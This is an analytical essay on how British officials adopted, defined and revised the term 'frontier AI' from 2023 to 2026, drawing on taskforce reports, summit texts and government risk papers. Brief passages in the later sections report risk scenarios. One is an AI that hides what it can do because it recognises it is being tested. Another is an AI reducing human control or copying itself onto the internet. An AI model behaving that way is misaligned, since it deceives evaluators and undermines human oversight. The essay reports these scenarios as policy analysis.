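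Other witnesses at the Lords hearing had doubts about the new priorities. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases its models openly, welcomed the taskforce but wanted the government to support work "behind the frontier as well". He said that France had put €40 million into open-source development since the taskforce began. He thought most uses of AI across the economy would need small models that organisations could build and inspect themselves, rather than models from the few companies at the frontier. Brooks had a commercial interest in this argument, but small open models did fit the taskforce's new name less well than its old one, because they can be foundation models but would rarely be frontier models.

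Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge and a former member of the AI Council, felt "a little annoyed" by Hogarth's remarks about the lack of expertise in government. He had worked with government for seven years and considered himself at the frontier of these technologies. Hogarth measured the taskforce's progress by its researchers' combined years of experience in "frontier AI", which had risen from three in June to more than 50 by early September. The term was therefore starting to affect which kinds of expertise counted, as well as which models.

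### The summit papers and the AI Safety Institute

The UK government first published its official introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 25 September. The government defined frontier AI as its main subject and named misuse and loss of control as the risks it would focus on. Officials kept "foundation model" in the glossary as the name of a technology, with Stanford's definition, and noted that frontier models are "most often foundation models". They now used "frontier AI" for the part of that technology that the summit would discuss.

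Other officials followed this usage. In October a paper from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) adopted "the government's chosen definition" of frontier AI and added that for the moment it mainly covered foundation models. GO-Science had been working on the paper since April, before ministers used the term, and the phrase "chosen definition" suggests its staff took the wording from colleagues elsewhere in government. Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, told the UN General Assembly about the summit, which would aim to pre-empt the risks of frontier AI, according to UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*.

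The name "Frontier AI Taskforce" lasted eight weeks, until the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the last day of the summit. In its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised that the Institute would test "new types of frontier AI" before and after their release. In the accompanying policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), officials mostly wrote "advanced AI" instead and noted that both terms were "contested".

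The switch to "advanced" seems to have been deliberate. On 30 October, the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described the Institute as the first state-backed organisation "focused on frontier AI safety for the public interest". Three days later, the policy paper used the same sentence with "advanced" in place of "frontier", as did Donelan's (2023) letter to the Lords committee, headed *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Officials gave no reason, but they may have wanted a broader word because the Institute would also examine narrow AI with a high potential for harm, and the government's definition of frontier AI covered only general-purpose models.

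The Institute took over the taskforce's evaluations and safety research. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the search for public-sector uses and the work on British capabilities stayed in DSIT as policy functions. Under the April plan, a single taskforce would have built the models, adopted them and made them safe. By November the body that tested them was separate from the officials who promoted their use, although both belonged to DSIT.

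Officials also applied the new name retroactively. DSIT wrote in November that ministers had announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April, and the second progress report said that in June AI companies had promised the Frontier AI Taskforce access. In both months it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce. The AI Security Institute's recruitment page, *Apply to join AISI*, says the organisation was "originally called" the Frontier AI Taskforce.

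### How the term could have reached officials

In the summit introduction, the UK government wrote that its definition of frontier AI built on existing ones "used by various civil society and corporate actors", but it named none of them. Any more specific account of where the definition came from has to rest on the dates and on who was in touch with whom.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, appeared on 6 July, a month after ministers began to speak of "frontier AI labs". Ministers can't have taken the term from the paper unless they had seen a draft, but the paper might have helped to give them the category. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier models as ones that could pose "severe risks to public safety", and the September press release referred to systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety". The resemblance suggests that somebody at DSIT had read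 the paper, but it is weak evidence that the paper caused the renaming, because "public safety" is a common phrase in government.

The companies are the most likely source of the word "frontier". Staff at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had used it in print that spring. Sunak met the heads of both firms on 24 May, and within two weeks the government was calling them frontier labs. The meeting and the promise of access to models are on record, but nobody has documented that officials learned the word from the executives. The joint statement from the meeting calls the companies only "labs".

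DSIT also employed Nitarshan Rajkumar, who would have known the vocabulary. He had paused his PhD to join in April 2023, and was the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. In the first progress report, Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety, but did not mention the choice of term. By September the taskforce had hired researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations, including Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

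Jade Leung, one of the three main contributors to the July paper, is the clearest personal link between it and the taskforce. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, she led governance work at OpenAI with a particular focus on "frontier AI regulation". She joined the taskforce in October, after it was renamed, so she had no part in the renaming as a member of staff. She was in a good position to influence later usage, since the AI Safety Institute made her its Chief Technology Officer in 2024.

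Divya Siddarth, another of the paper's authors, was involved earlier. The day it was renamed, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced a partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on new ways of governing technology. Siddarth and her co-founder, Saffron Huang, would join the taskforce on secondment. This must have taken some time to agree, so the taskforce was probably in touch with at least one of the paper's authors before it changed its name. But the two founders were to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models, and the report does not connect them with the new name. The taskforce also announced other partners that day, including ARC Evals, which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

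The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), where Jess Whittlestone worked, put the idea to DSIT in its response to the white paper consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*. The response recommended immediate standards for everyone who develops, deploys or uses foundation models, and "laying the groundwork for frontier model regulation" to reduce the risks from dangerous capabilities. CLTR wanted the frontier category in addition to rules for foundation models. Its response was one of more than 400, and there is no record of how much weight officials gave it.

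The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung worked, also had direct access to DSIT. According to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, GovAI wrote memos for British policymakers and seconded staff to the department. The report lists *Frontier AI Regulation* among the year's achievements and mentions that witnesses cited it to the US House and Senate, but GovAI does not claim there to have given the British government the term. A charity that depends on donors would have good reason to mention such a success, so the omission is slight evidence that GovAI was not the source.

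By the summer of 2023, nearly everyone the government consulted about advanced AI was using the word "frontier". Officials may well have picked it up from several of them at once, in which case no single source would explain the change.

### Regulators and the House of Lords

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, kept the older term. On 18 September, 11 days after the renaming, it published its initial review of "AI Foundation Models", and Donelan praised the CMA's work in her statement the next day. The term suits a competition regulator, which needs to know which businesses depend on a model and how easily they could switch to another, even if that model is not among the most capable.

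Donelan described the work of two other regulators without using "frontier AI" or "foundation models". The medicines regulator had set out its plans for AI and other software used in medical devices, and the nuclear safety regulator was running a pilot scheme for trying out AI in its sector. Both descriptions refer to a use of AI, as expected under context-based regulation. These regulators had little reason to change their vocabulary, because hospitals and nuclear sites have to be safe whether or not their software is at the frontier.

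The Lords committee named its inquiry after large language models. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, opened the hearing by describing them as a form of generative AI, "also sometimes known as foundation models". She wanted to examine the risks and opportunities of the next three years, and thought language models were specific enough to serve as a case study for other kinds of AI.

### Official usage up to 2026

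Since the summit, government papers have continued to use both "frontier AI" and "advanced AI". Ministers told Parliament that governments and companies had agreed to have "frontier AI models" tested before and after release. In early 2024, the AI Safety Institute wrote in its third progress report that it had begun testing "advanced AI systems". The institute's *About us* used neither adjective in its mission statement, which was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

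In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, again leaving out "frontier". The institute's *About us* page on the government's website now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". The *About* page on the institute's own website has almost the same sentence, below a link to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

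The AI Security Institute, which is still part of DSIT, was using both "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" in the summer of 2026. On 30 June it published a joint statement by Britain and Germany on "advanced AI safety and security". A week later it posted an account of how its engineers had used "frontier AI" to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform. Officials may prefer "advanced" for missions and diplomacy and "frontier" for the models they test. If so, they don't do this consistently, since the Institute also uses "frontier" in the title of its main public report.

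## What the official definition says and how it changed

In September 2023 the British government published two definitions of frontier AI less than three weeks apart. One, the dangerous-capability definition, covers models that could severely threaten public safety. The other, the relative-capability definition, covers models at least as good as the best existing ones, whether or not they are dangerous. Officials took the relative definition to the Bletchley summit, and AI companies accepted a version of it in Seoul the following year. It compares models with "today's" best, but nobody specified the date "today" refers to, and by 2026 the choice of date made a large difference to which models the definition covered.

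### Two definitions in September 2023

The 7 September announcement that renamed the taskforce included the dangerous-capability definition. It defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that "could have dangerous capabilities" sufficient to "severely threaten public safety and global security", as quoted in UKTN's news report that day, *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands*. Hogarth's progress report, published the same day, used the new name without defining it.

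Three days earlier, the UK government had been vaguer, writing that the summit would focus on risks from "the most powerful AI systems", especially risks linked to their "potentially dangerous capabilities". This wording left open whether a system had to be both powerful and dangerous to fall within the summit's focus.

The government's introduction to the summit defines frontier AI by relative capability. A model has to be "highly capable" and "general-purpose", and able to do "a wide variety of tasks". It must also "match or exceed" what "today's most advanced models" can do, but it need not be dangerous.

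The UK government first published its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on 25 September and last updated it on 31 October, according to the publication log. The log records a new date for an online question session, a summary of pre-summit events and a list of attendees, but no change to the definition. The log is incomplete, because it omits a change to the glossary's entry for "AI" from "products and services" to "software". But a copy from earlier in October defines frontier AI in the same words as the final version, so the wording probably dates from 25 September.

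On the same day, *UK sets up Frontier Taskforce to tackle AI's threats* (O'Callaghan, 2023), an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, still gave the 7 September definition, which explained frontier AI by its dangers. O'Callaghan most likely worked from the earlier announcement, so her article is not evidence that officials were still using that definition.

The government did not explain the change, so the reasons given here are guesses. One may be that a summit host can identify the makers of the most advanced models fairly easily, whereas finding out which models could threaten public safety takes the kind of testing that the taskforce had only just begun. It may also have been easier to invite companies as leaders in their field than as makers of dangerous products.

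The 7 September definition of "frontier AI" included possible danger. The new definition did not. Instead, the UK government stated in the summit introduction its understanding that the most dangerous capabilities lay at the frontier of general-purpose AI and, in some cases, in narrow AI. This is an empirical claim that could turn out to be wrong. Under the new definition, a leading model would count as frontier AI even if it proved harmless, and an older model would not count even if it proved dangerous.

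### Where the wording came from

The definition of 7 September matches, word for word, one that Anderljung and two co-authors had published two months earlier in a summary of their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, on GovAI's website. The paper's own definition did not mention global security. Nerlich noted the resemblance in a post for Making Science Public and dates the summary to 10 July.

The two definitions share 20 words in the same order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence and is much stronger evidence of borrowing than the phrase "public safety" alone. The summary also listed, among its open questions, how the proposed rules would fit in with "the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce", so it was written with the British body in mind. The match shows only where officials found a definition, so someone else could have suggested the taskforce's new name.

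The relative-capability definition most closely resembles the one that the four companies behind the Frontier Model Forum adopted in July. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as "large-scale machine-learning models" that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". British officials wrote "general-purpose" where the companies had "large-scale", and "today's" where they had "currently", but much of the rest is the same. The link to the Forum is an inference from this wording, since the summit introduction credits only unnamed existing definitions.

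Officials also made one substantive change, replacing "exceed" with "match or exceed". Taken literally, the Forum's wording covers only models that are better than every existing model, so a model would stop qualifying once it was released and became an existing model itself. The four founders can't have meant this, since they limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. With "match" added, the leading model qualifies for as long as it leads, and so does any equally capable rival.

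### The definition phrase by phrase

The definition does not specify how capable a model must be to count as "highly capable." The phrase mostly adds emphasis, because a frontier model must already match the best existing models. It would exclude a model only if the best models were themselves weak.

"General-purpose" and "a wide variety of tasks" state the same condition twice. They exclude narrow AI, such as a program that predicts protein structures, but officials did not say how many tasks make a wide variety or how to tell one task from another. A model that designs proteins, writes laboratory instructions and answers questions about biology could be counted as doing a wide variety of tasks or a single broad task.

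The main definition does not use the word "foundation", although according to the glossary, frontier models are usually foundation models. A general-purpose model built in an entirely different way would therefore count. The UK government's discussion paper for the summit gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as current examples, but stated explicitly that frontier systems might be built on another technology.

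"Match or exceed" raises harder questions, starting with which capabilities to compare. One model may be better at programming and another at medicine. If a model had to equal the leaders at everything, perhaps none would qualify, but if one ability were enough, a mediocre model with a single strength would. An average over many tests avoids both results, but someone has to choose the tests and weight them.

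It is also unclear how close a model has to come to count as a match. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, combines results from many tests into one index of capability. In its May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 (margin of uncertainty 155.4 to 165.8) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 (153.1 to 164.1). These margins overlap almost entirely, so it would be reasonable to call the two models a match. But Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored only 151.6, and its margin (148.4 to 159.3) also overlapped with GPT-5.5's. A rule that treats overlapping margins as a match would count models that are clearly some way behind.

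Officials did not specify how many models the last phrase, "today's most advanced models", covers, or whether it includes models that a company has trained but not released. The second omission matters because a company's best internal model may be well ahead of anything on sale.

The definition gives no test or score for these conditions and names no body to decide doubtful cases. The government acknowledged part of this gap in the introduction, where it wrote that it was working to identify where the frontier was and "where it may advance to in the future". Some of that work appeared in December 2025 in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that the best systems could complete software tasks that would take a human expert over an hour. On open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, models first reached the Institute's expert baseline in 2024 and later exceeded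 it by up to 60%. Officials would also need a rule for how close to the leading models another model must be to count as frontier AI.

These gaps did little harm at a summit. The hosts needed to choose a subject and about a hundred guests, and everyone knew roughly which companies had the best models. A regulator that wanted to impose duties on a borderline company would need a more exact definition.

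### Changes at Bletchley and Seoul

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a longer definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models, "including foundation models", that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. The definition also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

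This addition changed the structure of the definition. It puts narrow AI between dashes, so grammatically the condition about matching today's best models applies only to general-purpose models. On that reading, the signatories judged general-purpose models by comparison with existing ones and narrow AI by whether it could cause harm. The condition would be hard to apply to narrow AI, because a protein-design program may be better than any chatbot at designing proteins and useless at everything else. The word "relevant" does not clarify which narrow systems count.

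The countries also wrote that general-purpose models "could perform" many tasks, while the British text uses "can". The change might extend the frontier to models whose abilities nobody has yet brought out, though it may just be loose drafting. Elsewhere in the Declaration, the signatories gave developers a particularly strong responsibility for systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful", a phrase that again combines the two September definitions.

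The version that companies accepted in May 2024 is closer to the original British one. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers "models or systems" that can do a wide variety of tasks and that equal or beat "the most advanced models". It again leaves out narrow AI, and it also drops the word "today's".

The words "or systems" widen the definition. A system can combine a model with other software, such as a search tool or a program that lets the model run code. With good enough tools, a weaker model might match the best model working alone. The definition still makes the comparison with the most advanced "models", so that system would count as frontier AI even though the model inside it would not.

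The Seoul wording omits "today's", which makes it easier to read as a moving standard. The companies were making promises about models they had yet to build, and it would have been odd to compare those only with the best models of May 2024. Companies also joined at different times, and the UK government was still adding names to the list in February 2025. But the Seoul text leaves the question open, which has practical consequences because the companies' promises about models and systems concern frontier AI. If the standard moves, a promise could stop applying to a model just because a competitor has released a better one.

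### Four invented models

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on a general test of ability.

- Model A is the leader, with 100 points.
- Model B is nearly as good and scores 97.
- Model C scores only 70, but its developer trained it on a great deal of virology, and it could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.
- Model D designs proteins and does nothing else. It cannot take the general test, though a skilled person could use it to design a toxin.

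Experts have tested A and B thoroughly and found no ability that could severely threaten the public. The official definition has no rule for what counts as a match, so suppose a score within 5% of the leader's is close enough.

Under the dangerous-capability definition, C is the only frontier model, because A and B have passed their tests and D is not a foundation model. Under the relative-capability definition, only A and B are frontier models.

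The two definitions would overlap more if nobody had tested A and B. The definition of 7 September covers models that "could" be dangerous, which would include an untested leading model. Most leading models were more or less untested in autumn 2023, so officials may have expected both definitions to cover much the same products.

A year later, another company releases Model E, which scores 150, up from the previous best of 100. Nobody has yet tested it for dangerous abilities. The other four models have not changed.

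| Model | Score | Could it be dangerous? | Dangerous-capability definition | Relative definition, "today" fixed in year one | Relative definition, "today" moved to year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, former leader | 100 | No | Not frontier | Frontier | Not frontier |
| B, near-equal | 97 | No | Not frontier | Frontier | Not frontier |
| C, weaker but dangerous | 70 | Yes | Frontier | Not frontier | Not frontier |
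| D, narrow biological tool | None | Yes | Not frontier | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| E, new leader | 150 | Unknown | Frontier until tests rule out danger | Frontier | Frontier |

If "today" means the current year, E is now the only frontier model under the relative definition. A is as capable as it was the year before, but it no longer qualifies because of something another company did. If "today" still means the first year, A and B remain frontier models, E becomes one, and so will any future general-purpose model that scores 95 or more.

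The relative definition excludes C in both years, on either reading, although C is the only general-purpose model in the example that testers know to be dangerous. It would include C only if matching the leader in a single ability, such as virology, were enough. Both September definitions exclude D. The Bletchley wording could include D if the signatories considered it "relevant".

### Which day is "today"?

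Officials probably intended the definition to stay the same while the models that met it changed. The summit introduction shows that they expected the frontier to advance. The GO-Science paper of October 2023 also fits this reading, because it gave the definition without a date but described what the term covered "as of October 2023".

The literal text also allows the other reading, since "today" in a dated document normally means the date of the document. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the text does not make clear whether "today" meant 2023 or 2024 for New Zealand.

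By 2026 the fixed reading, in which "today" means September 2023, had become very broad. GPT-4 was probably the strongest model on sale when the summit introduction appeared, and its March 2023 version scores 126.0 on Epoch AI's index. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. It scores 140.8, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it with less than a quarter of the computing power used for GPT-4. Under the fixed reading, gpt-oss-120b would be frontier AI, along with a large number of other models.

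If "today" in the definition moves with the calendar, the category stays small, but models leave it quickly. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, which companies offer only through their own services. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An ability that only a frontier model had in January might therefore be available to download by May, in a model that didn't count as frontier because the best models had improved since. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year.

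The length of the lag depends on the test, so the missing measurement matters here too. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 tests published on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. This may be because developers can prepare their models for public questions, in which case the private tests are the better guide.

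A model can also be only a few months behind the leading models but score well below them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier. The leader by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. An official might say that GLM-5.2 was practically at the frontier if they measured the gap in months, but would probably leave it out if they measured the gap in points.

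Its successor, GLM-5.3, resembles Model C in some respects. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model for cyberattack skills, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Later that month the group reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. It is debatable whether this ability is severe enough to meet the dangerous-capability definition. But it is the kind of ability the definition was about, and on a strict moving reading GLM-5.3 is not frontier AI.

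### The case for a moving definition, and its cost

Helen Toner and Timothy Fist discussed the same choice in 2023, after a series of workshops on how American law might define frontier AI. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board, and Fist was at the Center for a New American Security. They saw the appeal of a definition based on risk, because risk is the reason for regulating frontier AI. But over time such a definition would cover models far behind the leaders, which is not what "frontier" ordinarily means. They thought a moving definition was the most feasible basis for regulation.

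Toner and Fist argue that nobody fully knows what the first model of its kind can do, so a government learns most by asking about the newest models. They therefore wanted to begin with reporting, perhaps through a register of large models, rather than with licences or compulsory tests. For reporting, it matters less that old models stop counting as frontier AI, since the government will already have information about them.

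A moving definition also limits how many companies it covers. In their July summary, Anderljung and colleagues expected new frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more in computing power, so that rules would affect only a handful of rich firms. Officials with few expert staff can concentrate on those firms, and they don't have to prove that a model is dangerous before asking to examine it. They also don't have to rewrite the definition every time the technology improves.

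The argument is weaker for rules meant to prevent harm. A model does not become safer when a better one appears. If its developer releases the parameters or others copy its abilities, more people can misuse it than when it was new, and this may happen just as it stops counting as frontier AI. A company starting to train a model can't be sure whether it will be frontier AI on release, because that depends on what its competitors do in the meantime. It could also avoid the label by staying slightly behind them. Toner and Fist accepted that governments would probably also have to manage risks from older dangerous models and narrow AI, and that one set of rules might not be enough.

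A later article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, shares some authors with *Frontier AI Regulation* and combines the two conditions. It describes frontier models as foundation models that are at the frontier in their capabilities and could also be dangerous. This is narrower than either of the British definitions. In the invented example, it would cover no model in the first year, because none of the dangerous models is among the leaders.

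Toner and Fist more usefully distinguish a "thin" frontier, which consists only of models with unprecedented abilities or scale, from a "thicker" one, which also moves but includes some models behind the leaders. The industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has since adopted a thicker version. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum made the definition broader than the state of the art so that more organisations could take part in its work.

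Under the Forum's rule, Model A in the example would remain a frontier model until Model E had been in wide use for a year. The best open-weight models of 2026 would probably qualify too, since all the estimates of their lag are shorter than 12 months. The Forum uses the rule only to decide which companies may join an industry association, and a dangerous model would still eventually stop qualifying. But unlike the British and Seoul definitions, the rule specifies how long a model remains at the frontier after a better one appears.

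## How the October 2023 government papers described capabilities

The official definition of frontier AI compares models by their capabilities but does not name any specific capabilities. In late October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the government published four papers that partly filled this gap. Three formed a report on what the models could do and what harm might follow, and the fourth suggested how companies could respond. The taskforce had only just begun to test models, so officials relied mostly on published research, company documents and expert opinion.

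### What models could and could not do

The main part of the report was the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), titled "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" on the government's website. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, commented on it, but it does not represent their views or government policy.

Officials explained that a model gains most of its core abilities during pre-training, the phase before any fine-tuning, when it learns to predict the next word in millions or billions of documents. This phase also uses most of the computing power.

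The discussion paper lists 12 things that frontier models could do, "with varying degrees of success and reliability". They include holding a conversation, writing working code, scoring well in school and university exams, translating, and directing robots. For nine of the 12, the evidence came at least partly from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic, which knew the models best but also had products to sell.

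The papers gave numbers for few of their claims. One exception was a comparison on calculus questions, where GPT-3.5 did worse than most people and GPT-4 did about as well as the median person. More typically, officials compared three models' answers to a single request to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall over. GPT-2 replied with irrelevant text about working together on a project. GPT-3 put the eggs on the book and the bottle on the eggs. GPT-4 first arranged the eggs in a three-by-three square. The example makes the progress easy to grasp but doesn't show how often GPT-4 would get such a question right.

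Officials mostly gave examples of abilities rather than measuring them. Models much weaker than GPT-4 could also converse, translate and write some code, so the examples did not distinguish frontier models from others.

Officials wrote that models stated falsehoods confidently, lost track of long tasks and lacked detailed knowledge of any particular company. Models also did worse when researchers reworded a question so that it no longer resembled the models' training data, which suggests they were partly relying on memory.

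The weakest systems were agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal without human involvement. A developer builds an agent by adding a scaffold to a model. The scaffold is software that prompts the model to write a plan, gives it tools such as a web browser, and takes it through the plan step by step. Officials wrote that agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. ARC Evals had tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles and failed to identify a company's recent recruits.

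### Why officials expected models to improve

Officials expected rapid progress to continue for several years because several trends were driving it. The compute used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade. Spending on compute was roughly tripling every year, while the price of compute fell by about 30% a year. Each year, better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given result.

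Because these rates multiply, a developer that tripled its spending could buy about 4.3 times as many operations as the year before. Better algorithms would make the total gain equivalent to 8.6 times as many operations. Developers were also increasing their training data by more than 50% a year.

Officials relied on scaling laws to get from these inputs to abilities. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how well a model will guess the next word given its data and compute. Models that guess words better also tend to do better on other tests, so average performance across many tasks rises fairly predictably. Officials acknowledged that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities the next model would gain, and that researchers disagreed about whether abilities really appear suddenly. This is a serious limitation for a government worried about weapons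 and cyberattacks, because it needs to know about those specific abilities.

Other improvements required very little compute. Anyone with access to a finished model could give it better prompts, tools or scaffolds, or fine-tune it on a small amount of specialised data. Prompting a model to think "step by step" significantly improved its answers to mathematics and logic problems. Officials concluded that models might be more capable than tests indicated. The official definition is harder to apply because a model's capabilities depend partly on what other people add to it after its release.

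Officials doubted that compute could keep growing at this rate past 2030 without new approaches. They calculated that if the cost of a training run tripled every year for seven years, from a reported $50 million for GPT-4's compute, it would reach $150 billion. The correct figure is about $109 billion, though few companies could afford that either.

### From abilities to harms

The discussion paper grouped harms into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. In the parts on weapons and cyberattacks, it described what models could already do, then what future models would probably do, and finally the possible damage.

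Officials wrote that models could give instructions for biological laboratory work and had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments. But these abilities raise the risk of an attack only if they let people do something they could not have done with a search engine. Officials said they did not know whether this was the case, as "studies do not yet control for this". They judged that current systems had a limited impact on biological and chemical security.

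Some of the evidence on cyberattacks was hearsay from users of underground forums, who claimed that ChatGPT had helped them recreate malware in other programming languages. Officials thought the models available then gave attackers limited help, because the models' answers were often false or useless.

Some studies had measured AI's potential for disinformation. In OpenAI's experiments with GPT-3, people could tell articles by the largest model from human writing only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. This shows how convincing the text looks but doesn't measure whether it changes anyone's mind. In another study, which came closer to measuring the harm itself, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with the side it favoured considerably more often.

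Officials wrote that an AI system could actively reduce human control only if it was disposed to do so and able to succeed despite countermeasures. For the result to be catastrophic, it would also have to control something important, such as military or financial systems. They thought existing systems' abilities were too weak to pose a significant risk. Some of their evidence for early signs of such abilities was anecdotal, such as a companion chatbot's user who claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". No system could yet copy itself and survive on the internet unaided, though agents could perform some of the relevant tasks.

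A high test score is therefore weak evidence of danger by itself. For misuse to do harm, someone must also get access to the model, get past its safeguards, gain something from it that they couldn't find elsewhere, and overcome practical obstacles such as obtaining materials.

### The Government Office for Science paper

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) produced the second part of the report, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which is headed "Not a statement of government policy". GO-Science staff reviewed the literature and consulted more than 50 experts, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Jack Stilgoe, who complained that October that the government had let industry set the summit's agenda. GO-Science warned that many of the experts who expected artificial general intelligence soon had a commercial interest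 in it. The experts' estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never.

GO-Science was more sceptical about test scores than the discussion paper was. GPT-4 had reportedly come in the top 11% on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university admissions test, but in the bottom 20% in a harder school competition. Test questions might have been in the models' training data without anyone noticing, which would inflate the scores. Models also did worse on planning problems when researchers gave the key variables random names, which may mean that they were matching patterns in their training data. The most extensive evaluations tended to come from the developers themselves and had little peer review.

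One passage in Annex A does not fit the official definition. GO-Science wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy than existing ones to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". But the best general-purpose models of the day already met it, because the definition only required them to match the most advanced models available. GO-Science seems to have had in mind a fixed standard of generality, which the definition does not contain.

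GO-Science identified five main uncertainties: how capable models would become, who would own and have access to them, how safe they would be, how widely people would use them, and how far countries would cooperate. It combined these into five scenarios for 2030, using workshops and a method for identifying plausible combinations of variables.

- **Unpredictable advanced AI:** Open-source developers combine existing systems into highly autonomous agents, and a few early users do serious damage.
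- **AI disrupts the workforce:** Fairly narrow systems from large companies automate many jobs, and the public turns against them.
- **AI "Wild West":** Many moderately capable systems are in use, and the authorities struggle with the amount of fraud and other misuse.
- **Advanced AI on a knife edge:** A company releases what it calls artificial general intelligence. It passes the agreed checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding something because it recognises the test.
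- **AI disappoints:** Problems with accuracy persist, and investors move on to other technologies.

GO-Science designed the five scenarios to help policymakers test their plans against difficult futures, not to predict what would happen. It therefore left out new government interventions and any scenario that was largely favourable. In three of the five, the main problems do not come from exceptionally capable models. Many users in the workforce scenario consider the systems technically safe. The systems in the "Wild West" scenario are only moderately capable, and those in the last scenario are still inaccurate and usually need close supervision.

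GO-Science found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could threaten humanity's survival. It added that many experts considered this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways for it to happen.

### Forecasts to 2025

The third part, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, is a short assessment based partly on intelligence. Officials expected generative AI, which produces new content, to increase existing risks more than it created new ones. They thought digital risks such as fraud and hacking were the most likely and would have the highest impact.

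Unlike most of the discussion paper, Annex B gives percentages for its terms of probability. Officials thought it "unlikely" (25–35%) that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025, and "highly unlikely" (10–20%) that open-source models would overtake the leading commercial ones by then. Neither happened, which is consistent with the forecasts, but two outcomes are too few to show whether the percentages were right.

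### Capability as a basis for company practice

On 27 October the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for the companies. It sets out nine kinds of safety practice, from testing models to protecting them against theft. Officials described it as a "potential menu" for a very small number of leading companies and made none of it compulsory. The companies also published their own safety policies at the government's request. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* named six: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

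Under "responsible capability scaling", the practice most closely tied to capability, a company would assess a model's risk before training it, partly by testing earlier or similar models. It would also set risk thresholds in advance, for example by deciding not to release a model that significantly increased the risk of cyberattacks. It would define each threshold by observations specific enough for different people to agree on whether a model had reached it. The company would commit to precautions for each threshold and prepare to pause training or restrict access if those precautions weren't ready. It might set lower thresholds as an early warning, in case a model's abilities grew faster than expected.

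Officials wanted outside evaluators to be able to fine-tune models and to test versions without safeguards. Users of an open model, or anyone who stole a closed one, could remove the safeguards, so a test with them in place would not reveal the full risk.

The guide uses the relative-capability definition only to identify the companies it is for. Its thresholds depend on dangerous capabilities, which it defines separately. In practice, this brought back the idea of danger that officials had dropped from the definition of frontier AI in September.

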